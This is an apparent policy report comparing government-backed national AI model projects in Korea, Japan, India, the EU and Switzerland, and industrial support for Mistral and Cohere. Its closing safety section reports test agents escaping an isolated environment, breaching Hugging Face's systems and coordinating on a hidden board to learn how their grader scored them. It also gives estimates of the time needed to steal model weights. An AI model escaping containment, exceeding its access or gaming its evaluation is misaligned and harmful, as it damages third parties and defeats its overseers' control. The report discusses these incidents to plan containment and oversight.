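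## State-led model projects in South Korea, Japan, India and Europe

Several governments were paying for national models before the June 2026 directive. South Korea ran a contest between firms, Japan backed a jointly owned company, India subsidised chips for a dozen developers, and the EU planned giant data centres. The Korean contest is the furthest along, and after little more than a year the government decided it needed a second, different kind of project.

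### The Korean contest

South Korea's science ministry launched a contest in June 2025 to produce home-grown models that perform at least 95% as well as the world's leading ones, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026). It chose five teams, each a consortium led by one company: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud (part of the country's largest search company) and NC AI (part of a games company). Kakao and KT, two of the biggest technology and telecoms groups, failed to qualify. The ministry planned to evaluate the teams every six months and choose two winners by the end of 2026.

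The state supported the teams mostly by lending them chips. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that each team had about 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026) reports that a ministry official valued six months' rent of the second batch at 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team. That is about $7 per chip-hour, more than three times the rate DeepSeek assumed for older chips in 2024. The ministry also bought about 10 billion won of training data for the teams to share and gave each team 2.8 billion won to prepare its own.

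At 35% of peak speed, 1,000 of these chips could do about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations in six months. Mistral used roughly that much for the Large 4 run alone, while a Korean team also had to fit its experiments and post-training into the same allowance. That was too little compute to expect 95% of frontier performance.

### The from-scratch rule

Teams could copy a published design, but they had to train the model from scratch. Naver Cloud's entry handled images as well as text, using a vision encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers a language model can work with. Naver took the encoder and its trained weights from Alibaba's Qwen models and left them unchanged. The company argued that the encoder was a standard part it could replace, and that its own staff had trained the language model.

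The ministry dropped Naver on 15 January 2026. KBS World's *Chính phủ Hàn Quốc công bố ba nhóm tiếp tục phát triển* reports that Naver had passed the technical assessment, but that using part of Alibaba's model went against the purpose of the contest. The ministry also dropped NC AI that day for low marks on performance and usefulness, although it had planned to remove only one team.

The rule is a reasonable test of organisational capacity, but the ministry didn't explain at the start how it applied to separate components. Training an encoder costs much less than training a large language model, so Naver could probably have complied if it had known how strictly the judges would interpret the rule.

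The ministry then offered an extra place and invited the losers to reapply. Naver, NC AI, Kakao and KT all declined (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't starts process to pick 1 more contender for AI foundation model* (2026)). Naver had trained a Korean model with 204 billion parameters in 2021, so the contest lost one of the country's most experienced developers over a component. Motif Technologies, a small start-up, took the place in February.

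### Dropping the top scorer

In August the ministry also eliminated Motif, which is harder to defend. Motif 3 had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry itself called Motif 3 the best model from outside the United States and China.

The August evaluation gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert opinion and 25 for users' opinions. Of the benchmark points, 25 came from the index and 15 from a Korean government agency's tests. If the ministry converted index scores in proportion, Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index was worth only four of the evaluation's 100 points.

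According to published figures, the four teams' total scores averaged 68.9 points. SK Telecom scored 70.6 and Upstage 69.9, so LG and Motif scored about 135 combined. Since LG came third, Motif scored between about 65 and 67.5. It missed third place by no more than about five points, and possibly by only a fraction of a point.

The vice-minister, Ryu Je-myung, said Motif was weaker on usability and practical application. The ministry had kept each team's marks in each category private, and Motif asked for the detailed scores. The ministry did not change the three finalists. Some critics had accused teams of tuning their models to the tests, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation, so the accusation didn't count in the scoring.

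A government that wants ministries and factories to use its model has good reason to score usefulness. In 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University goes further and proposes limiting an outside index to a pass mark or 20–30% of the total. He says that giving it more weight would optimise the national budget for a foreign leaderboard. But the other measures hardly separated the teams. Expert scores differed by only 2.4 points out of 35, and users' opinions of a chatbot depend partly on its interface. The outside index was the most informative evidence the judges had for choosing a host firm.

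LG's next model gives Lee's warning some support. LG had come first with the experts and the public but last on benchmarks. It released K-EXAONE 2.5 eight weeks after the previous version. By LG's own measurements, the score on one office-automation test rose from 16.9 to 74.6, and the new model roughly matched DeepSeek's lighter model. LG also cut the number of supported languages from ten to two, Korean and English. It published no Korean-language scores, although the previous version had trailed Chinese models on Korean professional knowledge (이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*).

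The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, ran LG AI Research, one of the contest's entrants, until he joined the government in 2025. Canada has a similar problem with Pichette. In both countries, the appearance of a conflict of interest matters even if the official takes no part in the decisions.

### Where the Korean models stand

By early December 2026 the three remaining teams were preparing for a final evaluation in February 2027, about two months later than planned. Their models score poorly on version 5.0.2 of the Artificial Analysis index. On 2 December, Upstage's Solar Pro 4 had 14 points, SK Telecom's A.X K2 had 9 and LG's K-EXAONE had 8, compared with 66 for Claude Fable 5.2 (ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*). Most of the fall in scores since August is due to harder tests, and the LG model listed may not be its newest. Still, Mistral had 26 on version 5 in November,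 and 95% of the leader's score would be 63.

The South Korean government is creating demand for Korean models through "AI for all", a free public service built by teams under SK Telecom, KT and Kakao and due to open on 15 December (The Korea Times' *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026)). ITHome reports that each team must get at least half of its model use from its own Korean-trained models and at least another 30% from other Korean firms' models. Foreign models may make up a small remainder, but without subsidy. This makes the state a dependable anchor customer for Korean developers, but the quotas limit which models the public can use. The government claims that the service performs 90% as well as paid foreign ones, without explaining how it measured this.

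### From contest to company

In September the ministry announced a separate frontier project with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) of state money. Ryu explained the change in 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. Companies and experts had told the ministry that a team with 1,000 chips could not keep up with the frontier, and that the ministry should concentrate its resources rather than divide them. They were right about the scale, but concentration alone would have changed little, because all three teams' chips together would make a cluster of about 3,000, smaller than the one Mistral used for Large 4.

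The plan sets aside 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data, and private investors must match the state's money (Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The chip budget works out to about $290,000 a chip, nearly five times what Mistral paid for the previous generation. It probably also covers buildings, networks and years of running costs, or else 10,000 chips is a minimum, as Bae has spoken of 10,000 or more.

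Opposition MP Park Jeong-ha told parliament that the private share would be 11 trillion won, giving the company 16 trillion won (about $12 billion) of capital. A modest follower with 100,000 Blackwell chips might cost that much over four years. The ministry has spoken only of private money matching its own, which would bring the total closer to $7 billion.

Park also called the plan a gift to whoever wins it. Bae replied that the ministry had changed the plan to avoid favouritism (이, 2026, *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다"*). The ministry first meant to give the work to the contest's two winners as a grant, but a jump from 1,000 chips to more than 10,000 would have looked like a handout to chosen firms, so it switched to an open call and an equity investment. In late October the government still hadn't decided whether to create a special company or how much of it the public would own. It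 is also considering some advantage for the two contest winners, so the original plan may survive in a weaker form.

The officials disagree about what the project is for. Bae says it began in April because of Claude Mythos, which South Korea cannot use, and promises a model that can respond to such threats (이 (2026), in *종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보"*). Ryu calls equal competition with the Americans unrealistic and aims to come close to the best Chinese open models. Kimi K3, the strongest of these in July, was far behind American models at hacking, so a model could meet Ryu's target without providing the cyber defence Bae wants.

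South Korea's parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, giving the science ministry 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and training people (The Korea Times, *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year*, 2026). That is close to the sum for the frontier project, but the announcement didn't mention the project. The ministry intended to open the call as soon as the budget passed and choose the recipient around February. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Korea University professor Lee Seong-yeob, who doubts that anyone would use the contest's models once a better Korean one existed.

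### Japan's jointly owned developer

Since 2024 Japan's economy ministry has given small grants for rented computing power to dozens of projects, including some of Preferred Networks' work, under a programme called GENIAC. In December 2025 the Japanese press reported a much larger plan to give a single new company about ¥1 trillion (roughly $6.5 billion) over five years. The company would train a model of about a trillion parameters, mainly for use in robots and factories. For 2026 the government budgeted ¥387 billion for domestic models, data and AI for machines.

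Reports in April 2026 named SoftBank, NEC, Honda and Sony as the main founders, with banks and other manufacturers taking smaller stakes. The owners would also be natural first customers, and Honda and Sony have machine data that a language-model start-up couldn't buy. But their interests differ. SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and SoftBank and NEC already make their own language models. If the joint model disappoints, each owner can go back to its own supplier, and it's unclear which of them would pay to rescue the company.

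The state's share is about $1.3 billion a year, around a hundredth of what Leicht's project would spend. But it is more than any other government in this section has promised to a single developer, unless South Korea's call leads to a larger commitment.

### India's shared chips

The IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024 with ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion) over five years, subsidises computing for many users rather than trying to create a national champion. Start-ups, universities and companies apply for time on chips in private data centres that the government has signed up. By late 2025 the scheme had about 38,000 chips, rented at an average of around ₹65 (under a dollar) an hour. The chips belong to different companies and are in different places, so they do not form a single training cluster.

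The Indian government chose Sarvam in April 2025 to build national language models, then Soket, Gnani and Gan AI, and later eight others, including BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. It awarded Sarvam the use of 4,096 H100 chips for six months. If all of them had arrived on time and run throughout, they could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some thirty times the estimated training compute of Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model. Sarvam also needed chips for smaller models and experiments, but these don't explain the whole difference. Late delivery, data or a lack of experienced staff probably limited the run more than the size of the award did.

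Spreading the awards across twelve developers helped several of them cover Indian languages that foreign models handle badly. But it left even Sarvam, which received the largest award, without enough to approach the frontier.

### The EU's gigafactories

In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Companies and governments sent in 76 expressions of interest covering 60 sites. Under the rules, the EU pays up to 17% of a site's capital cost, the host countries at least match that, and private investors supply the rest. At Bernstein's price for Blackwell chips, five such sites would need about €35 billion. None was operating by late 2026.

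The sponsors will want to fill each site with paying customers, so a laboratory that needs 50,000 chips at once will compete with other customers unless the funding terms reserve a large block of machines for months. The Commission has handled model development separately. Its Frontier AI Initiative, announced in October 2025, is meant to bring companies and researchers together, and a related competition offers public supercomputer time for an open model of at least 400 billion parameters.

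Earlier EU awards were small. In 2024 four start-ups in a Commission contest each won two million chip-hours, a third of what the Swiss used for Apertus. A later consortium, OpenEuroLLM, divides a budget of €37.4 million among about twenty organisations. These programmes have supported work on European languages and trained researchers, but none has tested whether a European team can manage a training run on tens of thousands of chips.

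### Apertus, a model with no host firm

Switzerland developed its model, Apertus, at its two federal technology institutes, ETH Zurich and EPFL, rather than through a contest or a company. Researchers there trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, which the national supercomputing centre had already bought for science. Their wider programme had about 20 million Swiss francs of public research money, not counting computing time. The institutes published the weights, training code, data recipe and intermediate checkpoints under a licence that allows commercial use. Swisscom, the state-controlled telecoms company, offers the model to its customers.

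This avoids many of the custody and takeover problems that come with a host firm, because everything another team would need is public and nobody can buy the project. But researchers share Alps with other scientists, so a much longer run would take machine time from climate and physics work. Universities can't match the salaries at AI laboratories, and students leave when they graduate. The post-training may be light partly because no one's job depends on winning customers.

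### Comparing the designs

| Project | How the state chooses | Who owns the model | Compute | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, contest | Elimination rounds | The teams | About 1,000 B200 chips per team | The team loses its chips |
| South Korea, frontier project | Open call | Undecided; the state will hold shares | At least 10,000 Vera Rubin chips | No published plan |
| Japan | One joint company | The company | Undisclosed | No second developer at that scale |
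| India | Applications | The developers | Up to 4,096 H100 chips | Small losses, spread widely |
| EU gigafactories | Bids for sites | Whoever rents the machines | About 100,000 chips per site, planned | The site finds other customers |
| Switzerland | Public institutes | Anyone can use it | 4,096 chips for the run | Researchers keep the skills and the machine |

None of these projects comes close to the American leaders in computing power. Even if a Vera Rubin chip did three times the work of a Blackwell, South Korea's 10,000 Rubin chips would equal 30,000 Blackwells, less than a third of a 100,000-chip cluster. The gigafactories would be large enough if a single laboratory could use one.

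What a state owns depends on how it supports the project. A government that lends chips, as South Korea and India did, gets a better domestic industry and sometimes published weights, but no say over what the firm does next. Equity could give South Korea a say in the frontier project, but the ministry had not settled the size of its stake or any special rights.

Every six months, the contest showed the ministry what each team could produce, for about $30 million a team, and the ministry could stop paying. If the government instead put trillions of won into shares in one company, bad news would come later, and ministers would have reasons to play it down. The contest handled its losers badly, though. Ryu said Motif, the best-scoring Korean team of the summer, could apply to the government's ordinary programmes but would get no special help, so it left the project with nothing. Ahn Kwang-seop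 of Sejong University argued in September that what the losing teams achieved in their next six months would show whether the government had kept its promise to build an industry.

The two approaches can run side by side. Keeping South Korea's two contest winners supplied with chips would cost around 160 billion won a year, about 3% of the frontier project's state funding. The country would then have teams that could take over or supply staff if the frontier company fails. That backup would be worth the cost even if few people use the winners' models, as Lee Seong-yeob expects.

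## What domestic industry can supply

The Korean and Japanese plans both rely on private companies for part of their funding. Established companies can also give a developer things that ministries don't have, such as factory data and commercial customers. The table lists five contributions separately because a developer with plenty of one may still fail for lack of another.

| Contribution | What the developer can do with it | Example |
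|---|---|---|
| Equity | Buy chips and pay researchers before it has revenue | ASML's shares in Mistral |
| Long purchase commitments | Borrow against future income | European Compute Units |
| Specialised data and experts | Train models for work that public text doesn't cover | Samsung's chip-making data |
| Data centres and energy | Run chips without first building a site | Schwarz Group's cloud |
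| Distribution | Reach buyers it has no sales staff for | Deutsche Telekom's business customers |

### ASML's stake in Mistral

Equity is the most useful of the five for training, because the developer can spend the money on anything. The largest easily checked stake that an industrial company holds in a candidate host firm is ASML's in Mistral. ASML (2025) put it at about 11% for €1.3 billion, counting shares Mistral has promised but not yet issued. That fits the round's valuation of €11.7 billion. Some reports exaggerate the stake. Techzine's *Mistral raises €723M to expand its AI infrastructure* wrongly reports that ASML became the majority shareholder in September 2025, which would have cost nearly €6 billion at that valuation.

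ASML is Mistral's largest shareholder, however. It invested another €400 million in September 2026 to keep its stake near 11%, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, took an advisory seat on Mistral's strategic committee, so ASML, like Bpifrance, can't decide how Mistral uses its chips. ASML also earns only about 1% of its revenue in Europe, so it would have a lot to lose by supporting Mistral in a dispute with Washington.

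### Selling computing power before it exists

Mistral announced European Compute Units on 11 August 2026. A company that commits to several years of spending receives access to data centres that Mistral will build. It can use the units for any product on Mistral's cloud, from bare chips to finished models. Mistral argued in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) that pooled commitments could support infrastructure on a scale no participant could secure alone. It published no prices or volumes.

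The first five buyers are ASML, the Spanish travel-technology company Amadeus, the French consultancy Capgemini, the French shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. They signed for about five years with no early exit, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*. She points out that an order from an investor such as ASML is weaker evidence of demand than one from an outsider. Most of the other buyers also have ties to Mistral: Caisse des Dépôts co-owns Bpifrance, which owns shares in Mistral and lends to it, CMA CGM invested in Mistral in 2023, and Capgemini sells Mistral's models to its own clients. Amadeus is the only buyer with no other obvious tie to the company.

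Commitments like these matter to banks. Mistral's $830 million loan for 13,800 chips was Europe's first limited-recourse financing of AI chips, according to Linklaters, the law firm that advised the lenders. In a limited-recourse loan, the banks rely on the income from the project and have only a restricted claim on the rest of the borrower. They therefore want to know who will pay to use the machines. The interest rate and repayment schedule aren't public, but with five equal annual payments at 8% the arithmetic would be:

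annual payment = 830 × 0.08 / (1 − 1.08^(−5)) ≈ $208 million

Electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $31 million. The chips can supply 121 million chip-hours a year, so at an assumed price of $3 an hour, customers would have to rent two thirds of those hours to cover both costs. If those customers have signed for five years, the banks can count on the income. Otherwise the banks have to guess what a chip-hour will sell for in 2030, and will lend less or charge higher interest.

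The remaining third, about 4,600 chips, would be available for training. That is slightly more than Mistral used for Large 4, so a rental business can in principle also give a developer a training cluster. But renting out more of the chips would be the easiest way to make the loan safer.

The European Investment Bank has been considering a €1 billion contribution to a €3 billion Mistral GPU project in France and Sweden. The bank says European companies underinvest in such infrastructure because upfront costs are high, demand is uncertain, and it is unclear how long the equipment will stay useful (*TECH-EU MISTRAL AI GPU PROJECT FINANCING*, 2026). Five-year commitments deal with the uncertainty about demand. They also help with the uncertainty about useful life, because they cover most of a chip's working life.

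These commitments don't guarantee demand for Mistral's models, though. In the same August announcement, Mistral said it would also host other developers' open models, starting with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, so a buyer could use all its units to run a Chinese model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argues that this creates little dependence because the data stays in Mistral's systems, but he warns that Chinese upgrades may stop coming, according to The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation*. For a government, the units are evidence that Mistral can sell computing power, which is a different business from training.

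### If the capacity is late

Stanciuc notes that the buyers carry the delivery risk. Construction contracts often set a fixed payment for each day of delay, but Mistral has announced no such payment. Under its public terms, a buyer whose capacity arrives a year late has no stated remedy and can't leave.

A delay would also hurt Mistral. On the loan terms assumed above, it would owe about $104 million over six months without working machines, with no income to cover the payments. Lenders usually require a cash reserve or a guarantee from the parent company until the project is running, and either would use money Mistral could have spent on research. Mistral could keep serving its customers by giving them its training chips, or by renting machines from an American cloud, which would defeat the purpose.

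Delay is a real risk, since the 13,800 chips Mistral bought with its loan already appear to be late. A host firm's buyers would need to agree in advance whether late capacity extends their contracts, lowers their price or lets them cancel. The state could take on part of the risk with a guarantee, which would cost nothing if Mistral delivered on time.

Mistral's largest known buyer is Microsoft, a US company. *Microsoft's multibillion-dollar Mistral deal gives regulated industries European alternative to US-controlled AI* (Hsiao, 2026) presents their July agreement as a solution for companies that don't want to hand control of their data to American-run infrastructure. Microsoft is about as reliable a payer as Mistral's lenders could find. But the US government could order Microsoft to stop buying, and Mistral would then lose the income behind its debt in the kind of crisis that a national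 project is meant to survive.

### Data, engineers and chip design

Besides investing in Mistral, Samsung will combine its semiconductor division's design and manufacturing data with Mistral's models, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung to take equity stake in Mistral AI, jointly develop AI model*. The aims include predicting defects and finding the best settings for a production step. Public text contains little about either task, because chipmakers keep such knowledge secret.

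Samsung says the models will run entirely inside its own facilities. This protects its secrets, but the data probably won't improve the general model Mistral sells to others. Mistral gains a paying customer, and its engineers learn how chip factories work. The relationship isn't exclusive, since Samsung also supplies memory to OpenAI's Stargate project and joined Anthropic's investment round in May. Samsung, South Korea's largest company, gave this work to a French developer while the South Korean government was paying three Korean teams to build models.

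Other manufacturers offer more reusable data. Engineers test a wing or a car body with solvers, programs that can take hours to calculate airflow or stress. A surrogate model learns from many finished calculations to predict the result quickly. Mistral bought Emmi AI for this work and has partnerships with Airbus, BMW and ASML, according to w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering*. Mistral announced in May that Airbus had signed for five years and that BMW would use its simulation data to train specialised models.

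Solvers could also help train frontier models. A model can propose a part, and the solver can score it automatically, as reinforcement learning requires. Each manufacturer would have to allow Mistral to use its solvers and examples to train general models, and none has publicly done so.

It is too early to expect these partners to end Mistral's dependence on Nvidia. ASML doesn't design AI processors, though it could use Mistral's models to improve its own machines, for example through faster fault-finding and maintenance, as IO+ suggested in 2025. In December 2026 ASML, Airbus, Siemens and BMW were exploring a chip design centre, possibly in Veldhoven, ASML's home town. Siemens owns one of the three main makers of chip-design software, but runs that business from Oregon, where American export rules apply.

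Samsung's products are closer to what AI training needs, since it makes both memory and processors. Industry sources said in April that Mistral was negotiating with Samsung over memory supply (Jo, 2026, *France’s Mistral AI seeks Samsung memory for AI expansion*). Mensch told CNBC that owning its chips "should come at some point", but that Mistral relies on Nvidia for now (NDTV, *This AI Startup, Backed By NVIDIA*). A new training chip usually takes several years to design and manufacture, so a project starting in 2027 would have to do most of its training on other companies' chips.

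### Buildings, power and distribution

French industry can supply sites and electricity more easily than chips. EDF, which runs the country's nuclear power stations, has joined the telecoms groups Orange and iliad, the computer maker Bull, Capgemini and others in the AION consortium, which is bidding to host an EU gigafactory. A large data centre needs a grid connection years before it needs most of its staff. Mistral isn't in the consortium, so it would have to compete with other tenants for space there.

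A building contractor can't take over the specialised work inside a data centre. In an interview reported by VentureBeat (2026), Mistral's chief technology officer, Timothée Lacroix, described fixing faulty computing trays and optical fibres at Bruyères-le-Châtel to get the best training speed. This suggests that Mistral's own engineers do at least some of the hardware integration there.

Distribution is the cheapest thing domestic industry can supply. Deutsche Telekom invested €100 million in Mistral in November, and the two plan to sell AI services together to German companies and public bodies (Nieuws.nl's *Deutsche Telekom investeert 100 miljoen in AI-bedrijf Mistral*). The investment would pay for fewer than 2,000 chips, but Telekom already has contracts with many German companies that Mistral would otherwise have to approach one at a time. Distribution helps only if the model is good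 enough to sell, as the history of Germany's first candidate shows.

### Aleph Alpha

Jonas Andrulis, a former Apple manager, and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019. The company trained its own models and in 2022 released the Luminous family, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. Customers could run the models on their own machines, which appealed to German ministries and companies. By then the company had raised only about €30 million. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the German press treated Aleph Alpha as the country's answer to OpenAI.

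In November 2023 Aleph Alpha announced a package worth more than $500 million from the Schwarz Group, the retail company that owns Lidl, and from Bosch, SAP, the American computer maker HPE and others. Part of the package was research, business and licensing commitments rather than equity, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. German press reports put the equity at roughly €110 million and said most of the rest was research funding from the foundation of Schwarz's owner, Dieter Schwarz. At the price per chip that Mistral later paid, €110 million would have bought about 2,000 chips, with nothing left for salaries.

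In September 2024 Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build ever-larger models and turned to PhariaAI, a platform on which customers could run other companies' models. Andrulis argued that a purely European language model was no longer a viable business.

The Schwarz Group, which held about a fifth of Aleph Alpha's shares, then gained influence over strategy and appointments. Reto Spoerri, who had run Lidl's online business, became co-chief executive in August 2025. By October Andrulis had stepped down as chief executive, and the company offered him a seat on its advisory board. Early in 2026 the company cut about 50 jobs, and Andrulis told the Swiss newspaper NZZ that he had left for good. NZZ reported that he had been forced out, and he declined to comment on Schwarz's influence. In April Cohere agreed to buy Aleph Alpha, offering one Cohere share for every nine of Aleph Alpha's.

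The founders' experience probably accounts for more of the difference between Mistral and Aleph Alpha than chips do, at least in the early years. Mistral's founders had worked on large models at Meta and DeepMind. The company started in June 2023 with €105 million, about as much as Aleph Alpha's reported equity that year, and released a model that developers around the world adopted within four months. Too little compute may also explain some of the difference. After Meta released Llama 2, a free 70-billion-parameter model, in July 2023, customers had little reason to pay for an older model of the same size. Aleph Alpha couldn't afford the much larger runs it would have needed to stay ahead.

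The argument that Aleph Alpha had the wrong investors is partly right. Research commitments and licence fees are tied to specific purposes, so a company can't easily use them to fund a large training run, whereas venture investors would have given cash. However, Schwarz's executives arrived almost a year after the company had abandoned frontier models, so they didn't make that decision as managers. Schwarz may have influenced it earlier by declining to invest more, but there is too little public evidence to tell.

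Andrulis said he changed course because there was no market for a European model. A year later, Mistral had €1.4 billion in total contracts, about half of them from within the EU, according to The Star's *Mistral emerges as Europe’s best AI hope* (2025). European buyers would therefore pay a European developer, although some of those contracts cover engineering help as well as models. Andrulis was also judging the market before the June 2026 directive made buyers nervous. He was probably right that nobody would pay extra for a European model that was no better than a free one.

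The most likely explanation is that Aleph Alpha had too few people and too little cash to keep its models ahead of free ones, and most of what its industrial backers gave it couldn't fix this. A government considering a similar package today should ask how much of it the developer can spend on chips and researchers.

### The Schwarz Group's present role

Schwarz is backing Cohere much as it backed Aleph Alpha, but with more money. Its Lidl and Kaufland shops have annual sales of about €175 billion, so it can afford investments that would strain most European technology companies. In April it pledged $600 million (about €500 million), and in October it led Cohere's new funding round. Schwarz's cloud service, STACKIT, which began as the group's internal computing system, will host Cohere's models. This gives Cohere a European alternative to renting from CoreWeave, at least for serving customers.

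STACKIT could eventually support training too. In November 2025 Schwarz announced an €11 billion data centre at Lübbenau, south-east of Berlin, on the site of a former coal power station. The first phase is due by the end of 2027. The site has room for up to 100,000 AI chips, though its planned 200 MW grid connection would power only about 77,000 chips like Mistral's. The 100,000 figure is capacity rather than an order, and Schwarz will also need the site to serve its shops and other cloud customers. If Cohere got a quarter of the 77,000, it would have about 19,000 chips in one place, five times the cluster behind Large 4.

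The group would then be Cohere's investor, landlord, customer and sales channel. Forrester analyst Thomas Hutton expects the two sides of the merged company to share power, with Schwarz and other German partners supplying capital and political backing (ITPro's *Cohere's Aleph Alpha merger could create a transatlantic sovereign AI powerhouse*). Cohere is in a stronger position than Aleph Alpha was because its investors also include the Canadian government and Nvidia. It would be safer still if it could move its training elsewhere after a disagreement with Schwarz.

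### What a host needs that ordinary customers don't give

Software customers pay for a product that already works and leave when they find a better one, but a host firm needs companies to commit before the model exists, and at a much larger scale than they have so far.

The modest follower project would have 100,000 Blackwell chips and cost about $8 billion. If banks lent 70% of that on the terms assumed earlier, shareholders or the state would have to provide the other $2.4 billion, and repayments and electricity would cost about $1.6 billion a year. Renting out 62% of the cluster at $3 a chip-hour would cover that annual cost and leave 38,000 chips for training. If five anchor companies split the annual cost, each would pay about $325 million a year. CMA CGM's 2025 agreement with Mistral was worth €100 million over five years, about a fourteenth as much per year.

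Customers would also have to let the host take machines back for training. A large training run needs most of the cluster at once for a couple of months, and a bank that runs its customer service on those chips won't want to wait that long. Buyers with less urgent work might accept interruptions in return for a lower price, and the host could schedule its large runs around them. Without such terms, the project would own 100,000 chips but could train only on those its customers weren't using.

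The host would need permission to train its general models on at least some of its partners' engineering data, and it would need to borrow engineers who can tell good answers from merely plausible ones. Manufacturers have reason to refuse, since a better general model would also help their competitors. A government could offer them something in return, such as early access to the model. Companies would probably put protecting their trade secrets ahead of helping a national project, so the host should expect to get data mainly on problems the partners share, such as checking safety documents or translating old software.

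## Safety and security duties of a host firm

A host firm would have to protect its partners' trade secrets and its model, which foreign intelligence services would want. It would also have to guard against its own AI agents, which could do damage before any customer used them.

### The duties

A host firm's first duty is to test what a model could help someone do, such as design a biological weapon or attack a power company. Staff usually run these tests with the model's refusals and outer safeguards reduced, to measure its full ability. They also have to test during training, because colleagues start using a model inside the firm months before its release.

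The firm also has to protect its model weights from theft. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American think tank, described five levels of protection. The third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, the fourth routine operations by the leading intelligence services, and the fifth those services' highest-priority operations. RAND thought a company would need help from national security agencies to reach the fifth. Limiting how fast data can leave the building is a useful defence. Mistral's Large 4 takes up about 610 gigabytes when compressed. A thief could copy that in 81 minutes over a connection of one gigabit a second, but would need more than five days at a hundredth of that speed, which gives security staff time to notice. Mistral publishes the weights of its main models, so it has had less reason than Anthropic or OpenAI to build such defences.

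Containment means keeping agents in training or under test away from any system their operators haven't approved. When containment fails, the firm has to notice, be able to stop the run, and tell the authorities and the victims.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agents obtained credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. METR, a research group that tests AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly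 to work out how the test's scoring program graded them.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A legal reporting deadline would have made little difference, because OpenAI could not have reported its agents' role before discovering it.

Woodward and Rogoyski object to headlines about models "going rogue", because people chose to reduce the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment. They add that any organisation can practise containment on its own machines without owning a frontier model, so a follower could start now with the models it has. But OpenAI had far more money and experience than any candidate host, and it still missed the message board. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going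 back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, and Meta reported a similar incident in August. A new host should expect to make similar mistakes, and should spend heavily on detecting them early.

OpenAI later paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. At $11–12 billion over four years, the modest follower project with 100,000 chips would cost about $55 million a week. A two-week pause could waste about $110 million, or less if staff found other work for the chips. A chief executive with lenders to repay and a minister expecting a launch would be under pressure to continue, so the contract should also give the power to stop a run to a safety officer who reports to neither the chief executive nor the minister.

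### What the candidates have promised

Sixteen developers made the broadest promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. No one enforces these commitments. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models is also voluntary, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the makers of the most advanced models can use it to meet their legal duties.

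| Developer | Seoul promise | EU code (2025 signatories) | Own framework | Threshold and consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | Absent from METR's March 2025 comparison | Must set its own under the EU code |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes, as did Aleph Alpha | February 2025 | No threshold for dangerous capabilities |
| G42 | Yes | No | February 2025 | Biological and hacking thresholds, which require stronger safeguards |
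| Naver | Yes | No | June 2024 | Regular tests, with limits on release if the risk is high |
| LG, SK Telecom, Upstage | No | No | Absent from METR's March 2025 comparison | Korean law sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations |

G42's framework is the most specific of these. Campos (2025) says in *The EU Code of Practice* that SaferAI, the risk-management organisation he founded, co-wrote it. SaferAI also rates developers' risk management, so its co-authorship matters when reading its view of G42. The framework covers only models that G42 makes, so it does not apply to whatever OpenAI runs at Stargate UAE.

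Cohere's framework deals mostly with harm to business customers, such as leaked data or insecure code. This suits its current business, but Cohere would need a different framework before hosting a frontier project. The Korean compute threshold has little effect for now, since SK Telecom used about a fiftieth of that amount to train A.X K1.

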